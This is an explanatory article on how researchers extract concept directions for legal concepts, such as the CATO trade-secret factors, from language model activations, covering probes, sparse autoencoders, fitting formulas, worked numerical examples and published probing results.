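# Extracting a Concept Direction for a Legal Concept from a Language Model's Activations

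## Activations, directions and legal concepts

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing input text and producing output text. A concept direction is a fixed set of weights that turns those activations into a score for one concept. If the concept is "the plaintiff took no steps to protect its information", a good direction gives high scores to passages where this is true and low scores to passages where it is not. Researchers usually find the weights by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a label already assigned to each passage.

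Probing was common well before current models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places its peak between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations held such things as syntactic categories or sentence length. Researchers began probing for legal concepts much later. Probing appeals to lawyers because a model's answer doesn't show what produced it. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives the example of a passage that a model associates with reverse engineering, which means working out a product's secrets by examining it. The model might make this association because inspection would reveal the secret, or because of familiar wording or the commercial setting, and the output alone doesn't show which.

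### From a passage to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers (a few thousand in the models relevant here), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

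Each token has its own vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how the vector for "bank" starts with the word's general associations and shifts towards the meaning "side of a river" when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. Attention layers carry this context, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the firm left the formula on a shared drive without a password", the missing password can affect the vector at "password" but not the one at "drive", which comes earlier.

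Each activation belongs to one token at one layer, so anyone who wants a single vector for a whole passage has to choose which tokens and layers to use. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over every token except the first, and did this at three depths, roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each model.

### Scoring a passage along a direction

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each activation has three numbers instead of thousands. The passage about the shared drive produces the activation $h_A = (2, 6, 1)$, and a passage about a firm that kept its formula in a safe produces $h_B = (4, -2, 1)$. Let the direction for "no security measures" be $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. This is a unit vector, which means its length is one, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$.

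The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$v \cdot h_A = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 6 + 0 \times 1 = 6, \qquad v \cdot h_B = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-2) + 0 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

Because $v$ has length one, the dot product is also how far the activation extends along the direction. Multiplying that distance by $v$ gives the projection, the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For the shared drive passage, the projection is $6v = (3.6, 4.8, 0)$. The rest of $h_A$, $(-1.6, 1.2, 1)$, may hold other information about the passage, but its dot product with $v$ is zero, so it doesn't affect the score.

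### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers can compute the dot product of an activation with any vector, but whether the result means anything depends on how the model stores concepts. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. The idea draws heavily on early work on word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

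The idea that models represent features as directions is still a hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits a repeating cycle but does not fit on a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well.

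The weak version has plenty of support, but as Lee and colleagues point out, each positive finding holds for one model, one place in it, one definition of the feature and one set of test data. The definition can matter a great deal. Their survey describes an experiment in which probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The first result alone might have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. A legal concept may likewise look badly represented because the researcher drew the wrong distinction when defining it.

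*The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, makes the hypothesis more precise using counterfactual pairs, which are two items that differ only in the concept at issue. If the concept has a direction, moving from one member of a pair to the other should shift the activation the same way in every pair. This is a stricter requirement than a successful probe, which needs only a flat boundary with the positives on one side and the negatives on the other. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that, in image models, such a boundary does not guarantee a consistent direction. According to Lee and colleagues, the main mathematical results for language models cover only the last layer. Zhang and Ashley took their activations from well before that layer, so whether legal concepts have consistent directions has to be tested by experiment.

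### Probes, test sets and AUC

The usual probe multiplies each activation by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With the toy direction as $w$ and $b = -3$, the shared-drive passage gets a probability of about 0.95 and the safe passage about 0.10. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. Dividing $w$ by its length then gives the concept direction. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a more elaborate probe may learn new representations of its own, and its success would then show little about what was explicit in the model.

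Even a simple probe has thousands of adjustable weights, enough to fit accidental features of its training passages. Researchers therefore divide the passages into a training set, used to fit the weights, and a test set, used only afterwards to evaluate the probe. Zhang and Ashley trained on 3,932 passages and tested on 3,961. They kept passages that they had generated together in the same set, because near-duplicates across the two sets would make the test too easy.

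The reported score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three positive passages score 6, 4 and 2, and two negative ones score 3 and 0.8. The positive passage scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC does not depend on the ratio of negatives to positives, which is useful when most passages lack the concept. It also does not depend on a cut-off, so a high AUC does not show how many errors a lawyer would see once a cut-off was chosen.

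### Sparse autoencoders

Models seem to represent far more features than a layer has numbers. According to the theory of superposition, they can do this by giving features directions that overlap a little. Because of this overlap, a change in one feature can change the score for another. Suppose the model in the toy example also had a direction $(1, 0, 0)$ for "this text is written like a court pleading". Its dot product with $v$ would be 0.6, so moving a passage's activation five units along it would add 3 points to the "no security measures" score without any change in the facts.

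A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate such overlapping features. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features out of many thousands. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation accurately, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most features at zero for any given token. The SAEs that Zhang and Ashley used for the larger of their two Qwen models have 65,536 features and allow 100 of them to be active at a time. Each feature is itself a direction. Unlike a probe, which needs labels for a concept chosen in advance, an SAE learns its directions from activations alone. Researchers use labels afterwards to find the feature that best tracks a given legal concept.

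Researchers disagree about whether SAEs recover features that the model itself relies on. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that features may split into narrower ones or fail to generalise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and finds that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well the method works.

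### Why the legal studies use open models

Probes and SAEs both need a model's activations, but a chat window returns only text. Published legal studies therefore use open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Zhang and Ashley used Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, which they describe as small by current standards. The last figure in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, searched seven open-weight models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, for individual units that matter to legal tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether results from such models carry over to the large commercial systems that a law firm is likely to use.

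### Four things called a legal concept

Different kinds of legal concept need quite different labels, and a probe can be no better than its training labels.

| Kind of concept | Example | What the label records | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact pattern | The plaintiff took no security measures | Whether the pattern is present in the passage | An annotator or a language model applying an expert's definition |
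| Standard | Reasonable care | Whether the conduct met the standard on these facts | Several lawyers judging independently, or a court's finding |
| Principle | Due process | How much weight the principle carried, say from 0 to 1 | Constitutional lawyers, or a language model, reading the opinion |
| Outcome | Liable or not liable | The result | The court record |

Fact patterns are the easiest of these to label. Zhang and Ashley took theirs from CATO, an older computer model of legal argument that lists 26 legal factors for American trade-secret disputes. A legal factor is a typical fact pattern, defined by legal experts, that favours one side. For example, "no security measures" favours the defendant. Factors sit between the raw facts (a shared drive without a password) and the ultimate issue (whether the defendant is liable). Language models did most of the labelling. One model generated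 short passages, another checked each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. A blind human check confirmed the models' labels for 217 of 220 passages.

Applying a legal standard requires judgement as well as facts. An unprotected drive may be excusable in a two-person workshop but careless in a large chemicals company, so identical security arrangements can deserve opposite labels. Competent lawyers will also disagree about some cases, and labels from a single annotator would hide that disagreement. A careful study would therefore use several lawyers and report how often they agreed. A court's finding is more authoritative, but it exists only for cases in which the court reached one.

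A legal principle usually matters to a case by degree. Many constitutional cases touch on due process, for example, but it influences some decisions more than others. The natural label is therefore a number for the principle's weight in the decision, and the natural probe is a regression, which predicts a quantity, rather than a yes-or-no classifier. However, the number comes from the court's opinion, which the judge wrote after reaching a result, while the model may have seen only the facts and the question. A probe trained on these labels predicts how much weight judges gave the principle when explaining their decisions.

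Outcomes are easy to label because courts record them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared language models with Supreme Court justices, took the justices' votes in 1,398 cases from the Supreme Court Database, so nobody had to interpret an opinion. But an outcome is a poor guide to any particular concept. A defendant may escape liability because the information was public, because the plaintiff was careless with it, or because the claim came too late, and all three are recorded under the same label. A direction that predicts "not liable" could be tracking any of these reasons.

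### Decodable, isolated, used

Three claims about a concept such as "no security measures" need separate evidence: that a probe for it does well on its test set, that the model has the concept, and that the model reasons with it.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the label from activations on examples it was not trained on. Zhang and Ashley showed this for their passages, with a best test AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 for each of the 26 factors in each of the three models.

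A stronger claim is that the direction isolates this concept from others that tend to accompany it. CATO has one factor for information that a competitor could reverse-engineer and another for information that the defendant did reverse-engineer. A direction that responded to any mention of taking products apart would score well on both. A high AUC is therefore evidence of isolation only if the test passages include some where one concept is present without the other. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) also points out that when examples with different labels come from different datasets, vocabulary and formatting vary with the label, and a probe can succeed on those alone. Beckmann and Queloz give an example of better evidence involving an SAE feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for many descriptions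 of the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for famous landmarks could be too, so the researchers also checked that it activated most strongly only when the text referred to the bridge itself.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing the information inside the model changes the output in the way the concept predicts. A probe cannot show this, because it would score just as well if no later layer used the information. The evidence has to come from interventions: removing a direction (ablation), adding a multiple of it (steering), or swapping in activations from another run or another model (patching). When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge. Zhang and Ashley leave the corresponding experiment on legal factors to future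 work. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign social responsibility, tests separately whether a probe can decode each dimension of a judgement and whether intervening on that dimension moves the judgement as theory predicts. Separate tests are useful because the direction that best detects a concept can be very different from the one that shifts it. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) illustrates this with a case in which a linear operation can either detect or shift the concept.

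## How a concept direction is extracted from labelled legal text

Fitting a concept direction takes a few lines of code, but what the direction represents depends mostly on earlier choices about what counts as an example of the concept, who labels the passages, and which of the model's vectors to use. CATO factor F16, which covers information that a competitor could learn by reverse engineering, is a useful example because its definition is short and its boundaries are hard to draw.

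### Defining the factor and collecting passages

The catalogue that Zhang and Ashley used defines F16 in one line, but annotators need a fuller definition. A laboratory with unlimited money could discover some of the secrets of almost any product, so the definition has to specify who is examining the product, how long they may take and whether they can buy it. It also has to distinguish F16 from F25, which applies only if the defendant actually reverse-engineered the product.

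Suppose a firm sells pumps with a seal made from a secret polymer blend. A positive passage could be "A buyer could cut out the seal and have a laboratory identify the blend within a week," and a negative one could be "The blend changes as the seal cures, and no test on the finished pump reveals it." Both passages are about the same product, so a probe cannot separate them by topic.

Most negatives are less closely matched than this. For F16, Zhang and Ashley combined neutral business passages with passages about other factors. With neutral passages alone, a direction for "this is a trade-secret dispute" would have separated the positives from the negatives. They also left out any passage whose factors imply F16, because it is really a positive. For example, a passage in which the defendant took the pump apart and found the blend has F25, and it also has F16 because it shows that reverse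 engineering was possible. F16 does not imply F25, so a probe for F25 can use passages where reverse engineering was possible but nobody tried it as negatives.

Some researchers build matched pairs from the start. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took short extracts from Project Gutenberg e-books and had a language model write two texts modelled on each extract's sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for "ambition", a man announces that he aims for a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something. The sentence structure is similar, but the speaker, the verb and the subject matter all change along with the ambition, so these are not minimal pairs, which would differ only in the deciding fact.

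Changing two relevant facts at once causes a subtler problem, because a direction fitted to the pairs mixes the two. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) wrote 500 pairs contrasting appropriate and inappropriate sharing of the same personal information. Each pair changed both the recipient and the terms on which the information was shared. The equivalent mistake for F16 would be to change both how easily a laboratory could identify the blend and whether the pump is on public sale.

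### Choosing who supplies the labels

Zhang and Ashley had language models apply expert definitions to label text. This is cheap and, judging by their human check, accurate for short passages written to express a single factor. Abdelwahab and colleagues also labelled text with a model, and refined its instructions until it agreed with people on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples. Almost one label in ten could still be wrong at that threshold.

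Human experts label text more slowly, but their disagreements are informative. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles that three experts had labelled for environmental, social or governance content (ESG, a standard set of headings for judging companies). All three agreed on 92.3% of the Social sentences but only 87.0% of the Governance ones, and the best probe was also least accurate on Governance.

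Court opinions can also supply labels, but courts decide only the issues they need to. If the plaintiff loses because it published the formula, the judge may never say whether a laboratory could have worked it out (F16). The label for F16 would then be missing, and recording it as negative would put errors into the training data.

The remaining option is to ask the model under study whether the factor applies. Its answers take almost no effort to collect, and a direction fitted to them is suited to predicting what the model will say. But they are much less reliable as labels of whether the factor legally applies. Hazenoot and colleagues tested four models on the Governance sentences, and the models' yes-or-no answers matched the experts' labels only 76–84% of the time.

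### Running the model and choosing a vector

Researchers run each labelled passage through the frozen model and save the activations. They may enter the passage alone or with fixed text, called a wrapper, such as "Could a competitor learn this information by examining the product? Answer:". The wrapper's last token comes just before the model's reply, so its vector probably reflects that reply. A probe trained on these vectors may be accurate, but it cannot show that the model represents reverse-engineerability when it processes a passage about a pump without the question.

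The next step, pooling, reduces the vectors for many tokens to a single vector. Suppose a passage has three tokens with activations $(1, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(2, 0)$.

- Last-token pooling gives $(2, 0)$. The last token can draw on everything before it, but its vector also has to support the prediction of the next word.
- Mean pooling gives $(1, 1)$. It dilutes a fact that affects only a few tokens, such as a single clause about laboratory tests in a long pleading. On the other hand, the passage's score is then the average of its tokens' scores, so a researcher can check which words raised it.
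- Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate and gives $(2, 3)$. It preserves brief, strong signals, but the result may combine numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed for any of them.

Layers are easier to search because a researcher can fit a probe at each one. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B. Their probes on the last token scored close to 50% at the embedding layer, where the token's representation does not yet include any context, and well above that at every other layer. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models represent two ways of framing a moral question, Shi (2026) chose the layer with the highest Fisher ratio, which is the squared gap between the average positive and negative scores divided by the sum of the two classes' variances. Shi computed the ratio on separate validation examples, which avoids inflating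 the scores by picking the best layer on the test set.

### Four formulas for fitting a direction

Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation of the positive passages and $\mu_-$ the average of the negative ones. The simplest direction is the difference of means:

$$w_{\text{mean}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Adding this vector to the average negative activation gives the average positive one. With matched pairs, the vector equals the average difference within a pair.

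Wang and colleagues used a variant that can behave very differently. They took the difference within each pair and subtracted the average of these differences, which is the difference of means. They then used the first principal component of what remained, which is the direction in which it varies most. If every F16 pair shifted the activation by exactly $(2, 1)$, nothing would remain and the method would find no direction. It works only when the size of the shift varies from pair to pair, because the leftover differences then lie along the same line as the shift.

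The difference of means takes no account of how much activations vary within each class. A coordinate may have a large average gap and still fluctuate so widely that it is a poor guide to any one passage. The covariance-corrected difference of means, the direction used in linear discriminant analysis, allows for this:

$$w_{\text{cov}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The method assumes that positives and negatives share the same matrix. For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, $\Sigma$ has more than eight million distinct entries. If there are fewer passages than coordinates, the estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to each diagonal entry makes it invertible.

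Regularised logistic regression fits the probe from the previous section while penalising large weights. With $y_i = 1$ for a positive passage and $-1$ for a negative one, it finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for passage $i$. The sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, and $\lambda$, the ridge strength, sets the size of the penalty. Some penalty is usually necessary. When there are thousands of coordinates and few passages, a flat boundary can often separate the training classes perfectly, and the fit then keeps improving as the weights grow, without limit.

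As the ridge strength $\lambda$ becomes very large, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the class means of its training activations. With no penalty, plenty of data and normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix, it approaches the covariance-corrected direction.

For graded labels, the usual choice is ridge regression. An annotator might give F16 a grade $g_i$ of 1 if a glance at the product reveals the secret, 0.5 if it would take months in a laboratory and 0 if no examination would help. Ridge regression minimises

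$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The usual score is $R^2$ on test passages, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average grade every time. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this score for probes trained without the penalty. The probes predicted belief states, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process generating a sequence. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 token positions, tested them on 4,000, and compared the $R^2$ with the values for shuffled and random belief states. A study of F16 could make a similar comparison by shuffling the grades among its passages.

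### Two directions for the same factor

The choice of formula can change the direction a great deal. For example, suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. The average for passages with F16 exceeds the average for passages without it by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The first has a variance of 4, perhaps because it responds to all engineering vocabulary, and the second has a variance of 0.25.

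The difference of means is $(2, 1)$. The corrected method divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives $(2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$.

If the scores are bell-shaped, the AUC follows from the gap between a random positive score and a random negative one. Its average is $w \cdot \delta$, where $\delta = (2, 1)$, and its variance is twice the variance of the scores within a class:

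$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below a given value.

| | Difference of means | Covariance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direction before normalising | (2, 1) | (0.5, 4) |
| Gap between average scores | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of scores within a class | 16.25 | 5 |
| Fisher ratio | 0.77 | 2.5 |
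| AUC | about 0.81 | about 0.94 |

The cosine of the angle between the directions is $5 / (\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{16.25}) \approx 0.55$, so they are about 56 degrees apart. Two researchers could study the same factor in the same model with the same passages, make no mistakes, and publish quite different directions.

Which of them should be called the concept direction depends on what the term is meant to mean. The corrected direction is better for sorting passages, but its advantage comes partly from how it handles the noise. It gives little weight to the first coordinate, even though F16 makes the larger difference there. When coordinates vary together, the corrected direction can also give weight to a coordinate that the concept does not affect. For example, if the gap is $(1, 0)$, the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the corrected direction is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The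 second coordinate has the same average with and without the factor, but subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels noise that both coordinates share, which raises the AUC from about 0.76 to about 0.88.

If a concept direction is the way activations move when the concept changes, as in the counterfactual pairs of Park and colleagues, the difference of means fits that definition better. But it also includes everything that tends to accompany the concept in the training passages. If positives mention public sale more often than negatives do, part of the difference reflects public sale. Researchers use the same name for both kinds of vector, so readers need to check the fitting method before comparing results.

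### Returning to the original scale

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, coordinates with large values would need only small weights, and the penalty on large weights would have little effect on them. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised activations, but the model uses the original ones.

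The conversion follows from writing out one coordinate's contribution to the score. If coordinate $j$ has average $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, then

$$w_j \cdot \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j} = \frac{w_j}{s_j}\, h_j - \frac{w_j m_j}{s_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every passage, so it becomes part of the constant $b$. The weight on the original activation is $w_j / s_j$.

In the two-number example, the standard deviations within each class are 2 and 0.5. Dividing by them changes the gap from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ and makes both variances 1, so the corrected direction on that scale is also $(1, 2)$. Converting back gives $(1/2,\ 2/0.5) = (0.5, 4)$, as before. A researcher who forgot this step and applied $(1, 2)$ to the original activations would be about 19 degrees off and would get an AUC of about 0.90. That is high enough for the mistake to go unnoticed. (In practice, $s_j$ is normally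 calculated over all the training passages together, and the rule is the same.)

Shi made this conversion, dropped $b$ because it reflects how common the positives are, and divided the vector by its length. Many studies do not save the vector. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that most probing papers report only accuracy, even though the weights also contain information about how concepts relate to each other. In a legal study, for example, it would be useful to know the angle between the directions for F16 and F25.

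### Recursive feature machines and linear relational concepts

Logistic regression can learn only a flat boundary. A recursive feature machine (RFM) starts from a more flexible predictor and extracts directions from it afterwards. In the version that Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied to language models, the predictor compares a new activation with the training activations and gives similar ones similar scores. The similarity between activations $x$ and $z$ is $e^{-d/L}$, where the constant $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance $d$ between them grows. The distance depends on a matrix $M$, which sets how much each direction counts:

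$$d^2 = (x - z)^\top M\,(x - z).$$

At first, every direction counts equally. After fitting a predictor $f$, the algorithm works out how its output would change with small changes to each training activation, and uses these gradients to update the matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The method then fits the predictor again and repeats both steps several times. The concept vectors are the top eigenvectors of the final matrix, which are the directions that most affect the predictions. For a linear predictor, the gradient is the same vector $w$ everywhere, so the top eigenvector would be $w$ divided by its length.

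Beaglehole and colleagues obtained concept vectors from as few as 64 labelled prompts. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the extra flexibility of a recursive feature machine (RFM) over logistic regression mattered more when the test material differed from the training material. With the best single layer, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the RFM on a set of answers containing invented facts (92.8% against 91.6%). When they applied directions learned from question-answering to a more general set, the RFM reached 82.0% accuracy and logistic regression 71.0%.

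Linear relational concepts come from facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris is located in the country of France". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, approximated the model's step from the subject's activation $s$ to the object's activation $o$ with a linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$. They then ran the map backwards:

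$$v = W^{\dagger}(o - b),$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of the map. Averaging $v$ over several examples and normalising it gives a direction for "located in France", which should score highly on the activation for "Paris".

On Llama 2 7B, these directions picked the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier and 70% for simple averages of the activations. Subtracting one direction and adding another made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier and 55% for the averages. Chanin and colleagues used only facts that the model already answered correctly, so these figures are little evidence of how the method performs on concepts the model handles badly. The method could suit legal facts with a named subject, such as which country passed a given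 statute. In its current form, it does not suit F16, because whether a laboratory could identify the blend usually depends on several facts spread over a passage.

### Ridge strength and stable directions

A direction with a high test score may still depend heavily on which passages were in the training set. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether carefully choosing the ridge strength, $\lambda$, gives directions that are both accurate and stable. The method fits a regularised logistic regression to standardised last-token activations. For each model, layer and concept, it tries several values of $\lambda$, keeps the one with the best validation accuracy, and refits the probe. It then returns the weights to the original scale and normalises them.

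The researchers compared it with four alternatives on six models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six sets of human-written text covering such things as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. None was legal. With the layer chosen on validation data, the average test accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% |
| RFM | 86.4% |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace, which treats a concept as a spread of directions | 84.9% |
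| Logistic regression with a preset ridge strength | 83.6% |
| Difference of means | 82.7% |

Tuning $\lambda$ therefore improved the probe by about three points compared with using a preset value. RFM, though far more complex, did no better than the tuned probe.

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training examples and extracted the direction again, 20 times for each layer. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of resulting vectors. The median was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the preset probe. The difference of means was more stable than RAPTOR on average across layers, but less accurate. This is consistent with the effect of the penalty, since a stronger penalty pulls the probe towards the difference of means.

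Their theory gives a rough way to interpret these cosines. Suppose a fitted vector has a part of length $\alpha$ along the true direction and a part of length $\sigma$ at right angles to it, which is error. If two fits make unrelated errors, the cosine between them is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2},$$

and the cosine between either fit and the true direction is the square root of that. On this reckoning, 0.90 between fits would mean about 0.95 with the truth. But in the actual test, any two fits shared about 80% of their examples, so their errors were far from unrelated and the true agreement is probably lower. RAPTOR also beat the RFM on stability, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers left the RFM's vectors on the standardised scale and put the others back on the original one.

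A direction can be stable without representing the intended concept. If every positive F16 passage mentioned a laboratory, each refit would pick up the word "laboratory" and the direction would be very stable.

### Probes and concept vectors on company reports

The Governance label in ESG text covers such things as board oversight, anti-corruption measures and regulatory compliance. ESG text is not law, but among texts that people wrote and experts labelled, it provides one of the closest tests of how these methods work on legal text. Hazenoot and colleagues had 2,000 sentences for each of the three ESG headings and used four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For the linear probe, they fitted a ridge classifier at nearly every layer and combined the layer scores with a logistic regression. For the RFM, they took the top five concept vectors from each layer.

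They had expected the RFM to do better. On the same 1,000 training and 500 test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the first concept vector in all twelve combinations of model and heading, by 4.3 percentage points on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve. The accuracies for Qwen-3-8B are typical:

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
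|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.6% |
| First RFM concept vector | 89.2% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 92.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Classifier using only words and word pairs | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Best purpose-trained classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

(The top three rows use the same 500 test sentences. The word-based figures come from cross-validation over all 2,000, and the last row repeats published results.)

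The gap between the probe and the concept vector may be partly due to how the layers were combined, not just to the directions. The probe learned a weight for each layer, whereas the RFM score was a plain average over layers. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained a further predictor to combine the layers, but the ESG comparison did not include that step.

The choice of pooling method made a modest difference. With Qwen-3-8B on Social sentences, the probe scored 92.2% with max pooling, 91.1% with mean pooling and 90.3% with the last token. On Environmental sentences, the last token was best at 95.1%, with max pooling a tenth of a point lower. No method was best in every case, so a legal study would have to compare them on its own validation passages.

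The wrapper mattered more, especially for the RFM. Across seven wrappers on Governance, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors, 3 to 5 points for the last-token probe, and less than 2.5 points for the mean-pooled probe. The concept vectors were least accurate with the bare sentence or a short question, and more accurate when the wrapper explained what governance means. A study of F16 that used concept vectors would therefore need to report the exact wording of its wrapper.

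Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether scores from yes-or-no training could measure how much of a text is about a concept, using ten-sentence paragraphs in which zero to ten sentences were about it. The rank correlation between the score and the number of sentences about the concept was 0.82–0.93 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.41–0.83 for the average of the five concept vectors. This is useful for measuring how much of a report is about governance. Legal weight need not depend on the number of sentences, because one sentence about a cheap laboratory test can establish F16 in a passage of any length.

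The probe also beat the model's own answer in all twelve combinations, by 6.1 points on average, and the researchers concluded that activations contain information that the model does not show in its response. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the probe learned from 1,000 expert labels, while the model had only a short definition in its prompt. The probe could therefore learn where these particular experts set the boundary of each category. The word-based classifier, which had labels but no access to activations, was more accurate on Social and Governance than all four models' own answers.

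## What a probe direction is taken to show: four views

The competing explanations of the probe's success on company reports reflect a wider disagreement about what probes show. There are four main views:

- The readout view holds that finding a concept in the activations is worthwhile in itself, even if nobody knows what the model does with it.
- The measurement view holds that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe and its data as much as the model.
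- The intervention view holds that a model represents or uses a concept only if changing the activations changes the output.
- The composition view holds that one direction is the wrong thing to look for when a concept has several elements, exceptions or contested standards.

A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Zhang and Ashley, for example, defend readouts and also propose interventions. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science that help to compare the views.

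### Readable information as a finding

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first probes to about 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Before that, researchers mostly judged word vectors by how well a larger system performed using them, which did not show what the vectors contained. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models in 2016, and later work on language models often cites their paper.

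In law, CATO's definitions give experts an outside standard for checking a readout. A lawyer can label new passages using the definition of F16, compare those labels with the readout, and study the mismatches. Zhang and Ashley also list the SAE feature that best predicts each factor in each model, so that others can inspect it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of both F16 and F25 (actual reverse engineering), so a lawyer using that model might check whether it distinguishes the two.

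Readouts may also help locate errors. If a model's summary of a case omits the plaintiff's confidentiality measures, Zhang and Ashley suggest checking whether the measures are also missing from the readout. If so, the problem may lie in how the model processed the passage. Otherwise, it probably arose later, when the model wrote the summary.

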